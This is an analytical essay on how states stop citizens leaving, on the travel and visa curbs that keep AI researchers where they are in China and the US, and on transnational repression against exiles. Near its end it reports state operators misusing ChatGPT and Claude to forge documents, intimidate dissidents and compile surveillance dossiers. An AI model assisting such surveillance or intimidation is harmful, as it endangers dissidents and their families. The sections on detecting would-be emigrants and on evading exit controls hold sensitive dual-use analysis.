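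A ban for conduct abroad lasts at least six months from the date the person returns to China (Mok 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). A student who has criticised the government while overseas therefore has a good reason not to go home.

The decree does not require everyone to apply for an exit permit. According to a government website that rebuts rumours, it targets risky destinations and "individuals with unusual travel patterns", and does not affect ordinary citizens. Software is good at finding unusual patterns, but an unusual journey may be innocent.

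Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people are under exit bans. The rights group Safeguard Defenders estimates at least tens of thousands at any one time, not counting bans based on ethnicity, which it puts in the millions. It also found that the number of records mentioning exit bans in the supreme court's database rose from 89 in 2016 to 188,760 in 2025. These records can't be used to count political bans, because courts can also stop debtors from leaving until they pay, and the total depends on which judgments the courts publish. People cannot look up their own status, and many learn of a ban only at the airport.

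### Finding 100 people in a million

Preparations for leaving are hard to hide completely. A person may sell a flat, move savings, look up visa rules and ask a cousin abroad about jobs. East Germany's secret police opened letters and recruited informers, but people had to read what was collected, so the police could closely follow only a small part of the population. Language models can read far more messages than any police force, and other software can link those messages to payments, ticket bookings and phone movements.

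Police in Xinjiang had a cruder system before such models existed. According to leaked government bulletins, their data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training. The platform looked for many things besides plans to leave, including foreign connections. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the authorities imprisoned Uyghurs for contacting people abroad.

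Even a very accurate detector would flag mostly the wrong people, because so few are planning to flee at any one time. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning to flee. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 people who are planning to flee and about 10,000 who are not.

| | Planning to flee | Not planning to flee | Total |
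|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people the detector flags are planning to leave. A real detector would probably do worse. The government knows who has fled, but not who made plans and dropped them, so it has poor examples to train the detector on. People also change their habits once they learn which ones get flagged.

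An honest court could not convict anybody on such evidence, but a passport office can refuse people without proving anything. If each wrongful refusal costs the government $200 in lost business and goodwill, 9,999 of them cost about $2 million. Refusing everyone on the list is then worthwhile if the government values preventing each of the 99 escapes at more than about $20,200. It might easily value keeping a surgeon or a chip designer that much. If it cares nothing for the people it wrongly refuses, refusing everyone is worthwhile even if it places little value on preventing each escape.

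The government can also use the list to decide whom to question. If a second check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would narrow the list to 98 of the planners and about 100 other people. In practice, both checks would tend to be wrong about the same people, such as those who often phone relatives abroad but don't want to join them.

The detector's flags are more often correct when more people want to leave. If 10,000 people in the city were planning to flee, it would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 others, so half of its flags would be correct. But it would also miss 100 people who were planning to flee, instead of one.

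### Recording a departure and preventing one

The United States and Europe have recently built large biometric systems that identify people at their borders by face or fingerprint. Both systems record departures, but neither was built to stop US or European citizens from leaving.

An American rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 lets the government photograph every foreigner who enters or leaves the country. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025) explains how this works at an airport.

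1. The agency takes the passenger list for a flight and gathers photographs of those passengers from passports, visas and earlier border checks.
2. A camera at the gate photographs each traveller, and software compares the picture with that small collection.
3. If it finds a match, the traveller may board.
4. If it does not, someone checks the passport by hand or takes fingerprints. The system also alerts border officers, who may come to the gate.

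The agency says the software matches more than 98 per cent of travellers. At 98 per cent, six people on a flight of 300 would need a manual check. American citizens may refuse the photograph and show their passports instead.

The main purpose is to find out who has not left. The agency estimates that about 854,000 visitors due to leave in fiscal year 2022 overstayed, and without reliable exit records it cannot easily tell which ones. The agency also wants to be able to question a terrorism suspect or a person using someone else's passport before the plane takes off, so the same equipment can stop some departures.

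Turning this into a general exit control would not take much new technology. The government would need a list of people who may not leave, and airlines or officers to stop them from boarding. The United States already denies passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, a rule it enforced long before it had cameras at departure gates. But American ports generally have no secure area for inspecting people on their way out, and officers are not usually stationed at the gates. The agency expects to need another three to five years to cover all commercial airports and sea ports, and has not decided how to cover cars leaving the country.

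The European Union's Entry/Exit System records the faces, fingerprints, passport details and journeys of visitors from outside the EU who come for up to 90 days. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) says that the system replaced passport stamps in 29 countries and became fully operational on 10 April 2026. ABC Color's *El sistema de control de fronteras de la UE deniega 80.000 entradas* (2026) reports that it led to about 80,000 refusals, all of people trying to enter, in the year after the first countries began using it in October 2025. The system does not register the journeys of EU citizens, so a government that wanted to use it to stop them from leaving would first have to extend it to them.

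The system also still records departures unreliably. EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) reports that dozens of readers told the British consumer magazine Which? about missing exit records, which can make someone who has gone home look like someone who stayed too long. In September 2026, nine countries were still asking for more time to introduce the biometric checks everywhere. These are probably early problems, but they suggest that a state with 1,500 crossing points to watch cannot seal its border just by buying existing technology.

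### Money and relatives

A government may be able to keep people from leaving by limiting how much of their wealth they can take with them, even if it does nothing at the border. In 1931 Germany introduced a 25% tax on the property of wealthy emigrants, which the Nazis later used to strip Jews of what they owned. China limits each person to buying the equivalent of $50,000 in foreign currency a year. Families get around the limit by splitting a larger sum among relatives, but software can detect when many relatives send money to the same account.

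Chinese courts can also stop people who ignore a judgment from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Computers make this ban much easier to enforce, because the ticket seller's system refuses the sale and nobody has to track the person down. A government that paid most of its citizens' income as a benefit could go further and suspend payment as soon as someone appeared to be preparing to leave.

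States have also long threatened the people a traveller would leave behind. Amnesty International's *EU/China* (2026), a letter to the EU's foreign policy chief, accuses the Chinese authorities of imposing unofficial exit bans on human rights defenders and their families. The China Project's *Xinjiang exit bans keep Uyghur ‘agitators’ in place, divide families* (2023) describes similar treatment of Uyghurs. A parent with a valid passport will usually stay if their child cannot get one. AI adds little to the threat. It can help officials work out who is close to whom, but in most families the police could find that out by asking the neighbours.

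### Ways round the controls

Automation would make it harder to escape by bribing a guard, because a camera can't be bribed and the system can record every officer who overrides it. But someone has to maintain the list of people banned from leaving, and an official who can delete a name could take a bribe to do it. One corrupt administrator could also let out far more people than one corrupt guard.

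Biometric checks also make it harder to leave under a second identity, a traditional way out, because a person's fingerprints are the same whatever name is on the passport. iDNES.cz's *Devět zemí odkládá nové hraniční kontroly* (2026) reports that the European system has already exposed people with forged documents or several passports.

A genuine passport that a corrupt official has issued in a false name is harder to detect, because the face at the gate matches the photograph. The government would have to compare that face with everyone else's. If it held a billion photographs and its software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, each search would produce about 1,000 wrong matches. Fingerprints or better software would reduce that number, but officials would still have to decide which matches to believe.

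People who want to leave can also use AI to translate visa forms, compare countries' rules, apply for jobs and prepare for consular interviews. These tools help most with getting into another country, but using them is dangerous if the government can read what people ask. An open-weight model run on one's own computer is safer than a domestic chatbot, though police may still seize the computer.

By far the simplest way to escape is to leave legally, as a tourist or student, and not return. There are no false papers to discover or bribes to trace, and the traveller may not decide to stay abroad until after arriving.

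### What closure costs the state

A government can prevent this kind of escape only by also stopping many people who would have come back. China's border officers counted a record of nearly 700 million crossings in 2025, according to the National Immigration Administration's *China Records 17.80 Million Exits and Entries During Spring Festival Holiday* (2026). Mainland residents made 91.7 million crossings in the first quarter of 2026, according to agency figures in GMT8 Press' *National Immigration Administration* (2026). About half of these must have been departures, or roughly half a million a day, including trips to Hong Kong and Macao. A detector that wrongly stopped 1 per cent of these departures would block about 5,000 trips a day.

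Even checks that let nearly everyone through take time. 24tv.ua's *Вже з 6 вересня* (2026) reports that, according to the airlines' association IATA, a European passport check now takes 90 seconds, up from 20 to 25. Queues at some airports became so long that governments suspended the biometric checks during the summer.

Exit bans on foreigners can drive away foreign business. In July 2025 China stopped a Wells Fargo executive from leaving, and the American bank suspended its employees' travel there. The 2026 decree also allows exit bans on foreigners whom China has placed on its sanctions lists. A company that fears its engineers may not be able to come home will send fewer of them, or hold its meetings elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

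Automation could change this calculation. A government that gets most of its revenue from its own AI has less to lose by cutting its people off from foreign business and study, but it also has less reason to keep most of them. It would still be anxious to keep the people who build the AI, and they are few enough to watch individually.

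## Can AI researchers still change countries?

Very few people know how to build the most capable AI models. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees in early 2025, when its models made it China's best-known AI developer, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Firms offer large sums to recruit such people. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* mentions that Meta has offered $100 million bonuses to experts at other companies.

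In the exit and voice game, a government or firm gives way to people it badly needs if they could easily leave. AI researchers fit that description better than almost anyone. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The threat clearly worked, and Altman was back within a week. But moving to Microsoft didn't require the staff to change countries, and they used their leverage to rescue their boss rather than to protect the public.

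Governments worry that researchers who change countries can take methods to a rival, but these researchers can also take warnings. If a laboratory in one AI power were hiding a dangerous system, a former insider could describe it to people in the other and, unlike a leaked document, answer their questions.

### China's barriers to leaving

China's restrictions began as advice. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets and that the United States would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. They had in mind the Huawei executive whom Canada had detained at Washington's request. GZERO Media (2025) described this as a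 warning from officials in several technology hubs, not an official ban.

DeepSeek's staff soon faced tighter limits. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cites three people who said the company's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* reports, citing The Information, that DeepSeek's parent company was holding key employees' passports. Nobody has confirmed whether the government or the company's managers wanted these restrictions.

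In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

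All these reports rely on unnamed sources. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and it is unclear how many people need approval.

China's published rule is narrower. Its decree on exit bans, which took effect in September 2026, covers people who break the rules on exporting technology, not people who merely know something valuable. It gives officials a lot of discretion over those who do break the rules. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry can decide on a ban, and the clause does not mention a court. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the decree sets no limit on how long a ban may last.

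In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed extending its technology export rules to 23 kinds of AI technology. For the largest or best models, exporters would need a licence for unpublished source code, model designs, training methods and trained parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A senior researcher knows much of this from memory. The list was still a proposal on 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared, but exporters already had to register.

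It is unclear whether taking a job abroad would count as an export. The registration rules cover sales, licences and changes of ownership, but ChinaTalk notes that the ministry may add other cases. If it added work for foreign employers, a researcher might break the rules just by explaining her old methods to new colleagues, and then be unable to leave again after a visit home. This is a guess about how two sets of rules might combine, and no official has announced such a policy.

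These restrictions also give young researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted. Suppose a graduate thinks she has a one in five chance of later needing permission to travel, and would pay $500,000 to be free of the requirement if that happened. Staying in China then has an expected cost to her of $100,000, which may be enough to make a foreign offer more attractive. Chinese researchers already abroad have a similar reason not to return. China could therefore keep nearly all its current senior researchers and still have fewer in ten years.

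### America's barriers to entry

American AI researchers can usually go abroad without permission, but they may not be free to do the same work there. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they do all the work in China. American law also punishes people who take trade secrets with them, though it is much harder to prosecute someone for what they remember than for files they copied. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese firms.

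Another American rule affects foreigners already in the country. Export regulations treat sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country, known as a "deemed export". If a firm would need a licence to send a chip design to China, it also needs one before a Chinese engineer in its American office may work on the design. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt, and published research can be shared with anyone. The rule doesn't stop anyone from entering the United States, but it gives firms less reason to hire engineers who can't see the designs.

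Most of the obstacles the United States has added since 2025 concern entry. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on employers for each new H-1B worker they brought in from abroad. The usual fees had been $1,700 to $4,500, according to TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty*.

Twenty states sued over the $100,000 H-1B fee, and on 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. He suspended his ruling while the government asked a higher court to let it collect the fee during its appeal. That court refused in late July. Trump still extended the fee until September 2027 in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026), the government will probably argue that the court order does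 not cover the new proclamation, and employers will probably sue again.

Few employers paid the $100,000 H-1B fee. About 85 had done so by February 2026, according to a Center for Immigration Studies count cited in *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* (Financial Express, 2026). *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that the September proclamation gave a figure of more than 700 petitions that included the payment. The White House claims that employers' requests to bring in H-1B workers through consulates abroad fell by nearly 97 per cent.

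The fee matters least for the most famous researchers. It is 0.1 per cent of a $100 million bonus, and it does not apply to the O-1, a separate visa for people of extraordinary ability. But if a university wants to hire an unknown 26-year-old from Bangalore, the fee might exceed her salary.

The $100,000 fee also did not apply to foreign students already in the United States, and many AI researchers start out as such students. But in August 2026 the government proposed another fee, of $103,265, that would apply to these students, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026).

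US visa policy has also given students reason to worry, and Chinese students might understandably apply to other countries, such as Singapore. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews for about three weeks, then resumed them with checks on applicants' social media. That month Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. But by August Trump was saying he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

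Other governments have tried to attract researchers. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which young foreign graduates in science and technology can get without a job offer. Britain's Global Talent visa does not require one either. The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to bring in researchers, and Canada promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000, along with a faster immigration route for holders of US H-1B visas. These schemes give researchers more choice about where to live, but few employers outside the United States and China have enough chips to train a leading model. A researcher who wants to avoid both countries may therefore have to give up working on the most advanced systems.

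### Where researchers train and where they work

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, compared researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. The conference accepted between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo looked up where the researchers worked, and used the place where they took their first degrees as a guide to where they came from.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
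|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2019, about 38 authors worked in China for every 100 who had taken their first degree there. By 2022, the number had risen to about 60. The shift was smaller among researchers who wrote the top 2 per cent of papers, and 57 per cent of them still worked in the United States.

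The conference sample misses some of the people whom governments most want to retain, because companies increasingly keep their best methods secret. The figures also predate all the restrictions of 2025 and 2026.

Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. So China's growing share must have come mainly from people who never left or who went home soon after their studies. DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on the company's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

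American entry barriers could therefore do lasting damage even if they drive out no one already there, because each group of students that stays at home leaves fewer people who might settle in the US. Chinese exit barriers increasingly apply to people with no foreign degree and few foreign colleagues, who would find it harder to move even if they were allowed to.

### What detaining Qian Xuesen achieved

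The United States once tried to keep the scientist Qian Xuesen from leaving for China. Qian had come from China to study in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War, and in 1945 it sent him to Germany to question the engineers who had built the V-2 missile. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

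In June 1950 the FBI accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied, and the army withdrew his security clearance. He decided to go back to China. Officials seized his luggage and papers and locked him up for two weeks. The government then ordered him deported as a communist but forbade him to leave because he knew too much. He spent five years teaching at the California Institute of Technology under surveillance and needed permission to leave Los Angeles County. In 1955 the United States let him go, during talks in which China released captured American airmen.

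Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official in 1950, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

The detention achieved something, because any military secrets Qian knew in 1950 were five years old when he left. But China needed him mostly to train engineers and organise a very large project, which he could still do. While detained, he also wrote a textbook on the control of machines. Still, China would probably have built missiles without him, only later, because the Soviet Union gave it missiles to copy in the late 1950s and other Chinese scientists had also come home from the West.

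Secrets in AI go out of date much faster than they did in rocketry. If a researcher's confidential knowledge loses half its value every six months, a quarter of the value is left after one year and about 0.1 per cent after five. Detaining her for a year or so would therefore protect most of the secrets. A government that holds her much longer is doing so to deny a rival her talent, and it may get little use from her itself if she resents being there.

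The Americans' worst mistake came before the detention, when they turned on a man who had been trying to become a citizen. Their successors may have repeated it on a smaller scale. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme called the China Initiative, which prosecuted a number of academics over their Chinese connections, often unsuccessfully. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities towards the end of the programme, and 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers. (Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer.)

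### How long the leverage might last

Researchers can bargain only while AI firms need them, and AI seems to be taking over much of their work. Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it added that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second.

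OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". Under human direction, the system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favourable independent test, in which AI agents worked from the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents seem to lack judgement about which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, which is what good researchers are valued for.

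For a while, partial automation might give some researchers more leverage. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each finish five projects a year. AI then takes over 90 per cent of the work on every project, so each researcher can handle 50. If the laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 projects a year, it needs only 20 researchers, and losing one of them would affect 50 projects instead of five. But it also has 80 spare researchers who could replace them, so the 20 gain leverage only if they have some ability that the other 80 lack.

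If AI then acquires that ability too, the laboratory can let any of them go. A departing researcher would also have less to offer a rival, because most of the methods would be in the AI systems and their records. She would still know what the laboratory was doing, and her warning might matter more if few other humans knew. Her employer and her government would then have a strong reason to keep her quiet, even though they no longer needed her work.

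Researchers who want lasting protections, such as freedom to travel or a right to report dangers to foreign regulators, would therefore be wise to bargain for them soon. A three-year exit ban starting at the end of 2026 would still have more than a year and a half left when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

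## Can a government reach critics who have fled abroad?

A government may still be able to reach critics who have left the country. Efforts by governments to silence or seize their critics abroad are usually called transnational repression. In the most notorious case, Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018.

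Killing or abducting someone abroad takes agents or hired criminals, and causes a scandal if the police catch them. Getting the host country to act is often easier. A government can ask the host to extradite a critic, which means handing her over for trial. It can put out an alert through Interpol, which police in 196 countries use to share information, and wait for a border guard somewhere to arrest her. Or it can persuade the host to deport her as an illegal immigrant, which usually involves much less scrutiny by a court. Cancelling her passport makes deportation easier, because she may need a valid one to renew her visa.

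Other methods don't require the host country's help. A government can install spyware on an exile's phone, sometimes without the exile touching anything. The spyware can copy messages, track the phone and turn on its microphone, so it also endangers everyone at home whom the exile talks to. Threatening relatives who stayed behind takes even fewer resources.

China has also tried lawsuits and diplomatic complaints. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief*, Gyal Lo, a Tibetan scholar who fled to Canada in 2021, recently received papers for a Chinese court case against him at his Toronto home. *Transnational Repression* (Pousadela, 2026) reports that a human rights conference in Buenos Aires lost its venue in August 2026, days before it opened, because the Chinese ambassador had complained about its Uyghur speakers.

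### How many cases there are

The American organisation Freedom House publishes the best-known count. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by at least 54 governments. The 2025 figure is slightly above the average of about 114 a year over the previous eleven years. Detention (49 incidents) and unlawful deportation (48) were by far the most common methods. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* reports that 30 governments were active that year, and that China, Turkey and Russia have been the worst offenders since 2014.

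Freedom House thinks it finds only a small fraction of cases. It counts only direct, physical acts, which leaves out spyware, online threats and pressure on relatives. It relies on news coverage and reports by campaigners and international bodies, so it misses anyone whose family is too frightened to talk. It also excludes people the United States deported if nobody could find out what happened to them afterwards, including dozens of asylum seekers flown back to Iran.

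More than half of the incidents in 2025 took place in South-East Asia and East Africa, and only 14 in Europe. In The Straits Times' *‘Transnational repression’ worsened in 2025*, Yana Gorokhovskaia, who co-wrote the report, gives immigration restrictions as a reason. They stop most dissidents from getting far, so Cambodians end up in Thailand and Russians in Turkey, where the authorities may be willing to help the dissidents' home governments. A safe country that refuses to admit a dissident may therefore leave her where her government can still reach her.

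### Hong Kong's bounties

A government can pursue critics abroad even when it has almost no chance of getting them back, as Hong Kong has done. In July 2023 its police offered HK$1 million (about US$128,000) each for information leading to the arrest of eight activists abroad, whom they accused of endangering national security. They added five more that December, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US, UK condemn Hong Kong’s national security arrest warrants* (2023), and another six a year later. In July 2025 they issued warrants for 19 people, a few of them already on the list, over an unofficial parliament in exile. The list now has 34 people, according to AP's *The father of a US-based Hong Kong activist is sentenced* (2026).

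The first 19 activists live in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, all of which suspended their extradition treaties with Hong Kong in 2020. The bounties are therefore unlikely to lead to an arrest, but the authorities have made the activists' lives harder in other ways. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026) reports that the authorities cancelled 13 of the 19 activists' passports, questioned dozens of relatives and confiscated HK$800,000 from the former legislator Ted Hui and his family. Strangers have sent the activists death threats and sexually explicit fake images of them and their families. Kern's *Timeline of Arrest Warrants and Bounties Issued for Overseas Hong Kongers* reports that in January 2024 police raided the home of one activist's family and detained his parents and two sisters for questioning.

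In February 2026 a Hong Kong court jailed Kwok Yin-sang, the 69-year-old father of the activist Anna Kwok. He had bought an insurance policy for her when she was two, and in 2025 he tried to cancel it and withdraw about $11,000. By then she was a wanted activist living in Washington, and a 2024 law makes it a crime to handle the money of an "absconder". She told NPR that she had never taken control of the policy (*Father of U.S.-based activist sentenced in Hong Kong under national security law*, 2026). His lawyer argued that there was no evidence he meant to send her the money.

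The magistrate sentenced Kwok to eight months. According to AP, the magistrate accepted that Kwok had not directly endangered national security, but said Kwok's actions could make his daughter less likely to come back. He denied that this was collective punishment. By his reasoning, though, a relative could commit a crime by giving an exile almost any financial help, because money makes it easier to stay away.

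The campaign has not silenced Anna Kwok, who still criticises the government in public. It may have worked better on people who have never appeared on a wanted list. A single prison sentence can frighten many families, and people who keep quiet for their parents' sake are not included in any count.

### How extradition works

Extradition has more safeguards than any other way of getting a person back. Details differ between countries, but a request usually goes through these steps.

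1. The home government sends the host a description of the charge, the law and at least some of the evidence.
2. Police in the host country arrest the person, and a judge decides whether to grant bail.
3. A court checks that the alleged act would be a crime in both countries (lawyers call this dual criminality) and that it is serious enough, which commonly means at least a year in prison.
4. The court considers reasons to refuse. Most treaties exempt political offences, such as treason, and states may not return people to persecution or torture.
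5. A minister makes the final decision, and can often refuse even if the court has agreed.
6. If the host hands the person over, the home government may try her only for the offences in its request.

A government that wants a critic back has good reason to charge her with something like fraud, which is a crime everywhere, rather than with insulting the president, which is not a crime in most democracies. The extradition court does not try the case and may take much of the accusation on trust. If the charge is false, she has to show that it hides a political motive, using evidence mostly held by the government accusing her.

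Terrorism charges help a government get round the exemption from extradition for political offences. States have increasingly agreed that terrorists cannot claim this exemption, because otherwise a bomber could escape trial by citing a political motive. But each government largely decides for itself whom to call a terrorist. Vietnam brought terrorism charges against Y Quynh Bdap, who had co-founded a group defending the rights of the Montagnards, an indigenous people. Thailand sent him back in November 2025. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan consider the charges politically motivated.

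The host can also use immigration law to avoid an extradition hearing. In 1979 a French court refused to extradite Lorenzo Bozano, an Italian whom Italy had convicted of murder in his absence. French police later seized him and drove him to the Swiss border, and Switzerland extradited him to Italy. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1986 that France had acted unlawfully, but by then he had been in an Italian prison for years.

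Governments can abuse Interpol because it generally assumes that its members' requests are reasonable. It issues Red Notices to ask police worldwide to find a wanted person and, where their law allows, to arrest and hold them until an extradition request arrives. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but 45 people have to check more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, about one each per working day, as well as less formal alerts.

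After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol introduced extra checks on Russian requests, but leaked documents show that it still approved 90 per cent of them. About half of the people who complained got their notices removed, although people with a strong case are probably more likely to complain. Interpol cancelled its notices against two Salvadoran lawyers in Spain, but only after they had faced extradition proceedings.

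Freedom House linked 11 incidents in 2025 to Interpol. The law firm GYH (2026), which works on such cases, calls this a tiny share of the abuse and says nobody, including Interpol, knows the total.

### Why governments return each other's critics

Even bitter enemies have handed over each other's refugees. Many German communists fled to the Soviet Union after Hitler came to power in 1933, and Stalin's police imprisoned many of them as suspected spies. After the two countries signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, the Soviet Union handed several hundred Germans and Austrians to Nazi Germany, mostly by the spring of 1941. One of them, Margarete Buber-Neumann, went from a Soviet labour camp to five years in the Ravensbrück concentration camp.

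Stalin already distrusted the refugees, and his police had been expelling Germans even before the pact. Once he wanted good relations with Hitler, the refugees lost their remaining value to him as propaganda.

In South America, military governments cooperated because they feared the same people. In November 1975 the secret police of Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay agreed to share files on left-wing exiles and hunt them together. They called this Operation Condor. Uruguayan officers interrogated their countrymen in a converted garage in Buenos Aires and flew some of them home. The scholar Francesca Lessa has counted at least 805 victims of cross-border repression in the region between 1969 and 1981.

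Many of the victims had fled to Argentina while it still had an elected government, and were trapped when the army seized power in March 1976. The alliance weakened when Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over some islands in 1978, which made it harder for their secret police to work together.

China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001 and wrote this kind of cooperation into a treaty. The organisation's members agree to treat "terrorism, separatism and extremism" as grounds for extradition and not to accept political motives as an excuse. The treaty's definitions refer to violence, but China also describes peaceful support for Uyghur or Tibetan independence as separatism. In 2006 Uzbekistan arrested Huseyin Celil, a Uyghur who had become a Canadian citizen, and sent him to China, where a court sentenced him to life in prison. A shared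 treaty doesn't make enemies cooperate, though, and India and Pakistan, which both joined in 2017, accuse each other of supporting terrorists.

Recent cases involve similar bargains. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said deporting them avoided "retaliation from China". Kenya helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024, and its officials later defended this by citing trade between the two countries.

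Two governments can both gain by trading critics. Suppose that each of two powers shelters 100 of the other's critics. Each would pay $1 million to get back one of its own critics, and $400,000 to keep one of the other's, because of what the critic knows and the embarrassment he causes his government. If they exchange all their exiles, each power gains $100 million in value and gives up $40 million. Rivalry between the powers protects the exiles only if it makes sheltering them worth more than $1 million each.

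The United States and China could not easily make such a trade now. They have no extradition treaty, American courts can block a removal, and very few American dissidents live in China. But China could offer something else, such as a trade concession or the release of prisoners. Hostility between two governments may not be enough to protect exiles from deportation. In 2025 and 2026 the United States sent Christian converts and former protesters back to Iran to reduce immigration, not to help the Iranian government. According to a legal group that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite, American officials first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees to persuade them to return.

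Two AI poles would also share a new fear, the theft of dangerous models, and might sensibly agree to return anyone who stole one. But a researcher who took evidence of a hidden danger to the other pole would probably have broken the same laws as a thief, and her government could call her one, much as other governments call separatists terrorists. Such an agreement would need an exemption for people who report dangers, and independent courts to apply it.

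### What AI changes

So far AI has mainly reduced the work that familiar methods take. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a campaign that came to light because a Chinese police official used ChatGPT as a kind of diary. According to OpenAI, the official recorded that operators had posed as American immigration officers to warn a dissident in the United States that his or her statements had broken the law. The operators also forged papers from an American county court to get a dissident's social media account taken down, and spread a false death notice for another dissident, with pictures of a gravestone.

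The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched some of the descriptions to real events online, but much of the material came from other tools, and ChatGPT refused at least one request to plan a smear campaign. Thirty years ago, a person with a printer could have forged the court papers, but a government could not have produced convincing fakes for thousands of exiles at once, in their own languages.

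The labor AI saves in surveillance may matter more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including systems built to find and monitor dissidents. In one case, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a Chinese intelligence office dealing with religion used to need many teams of analysts, and that a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Human Rights in China says that an operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to compile dossiers on diaspora and religious groups. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such systems are.

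Suppose one officer can closely follow 20 exiles. Watching a diaspora of 200,000 would take 10,000 officers, which few governments would pay for. If software reads everything the exiles post and picks out the 1 per cent who seem most troublesome, 100 officers can follow those 2,000. Many of them may be harmless, but a government that only wants to frighten people can tolerate a lot of such mistakes.

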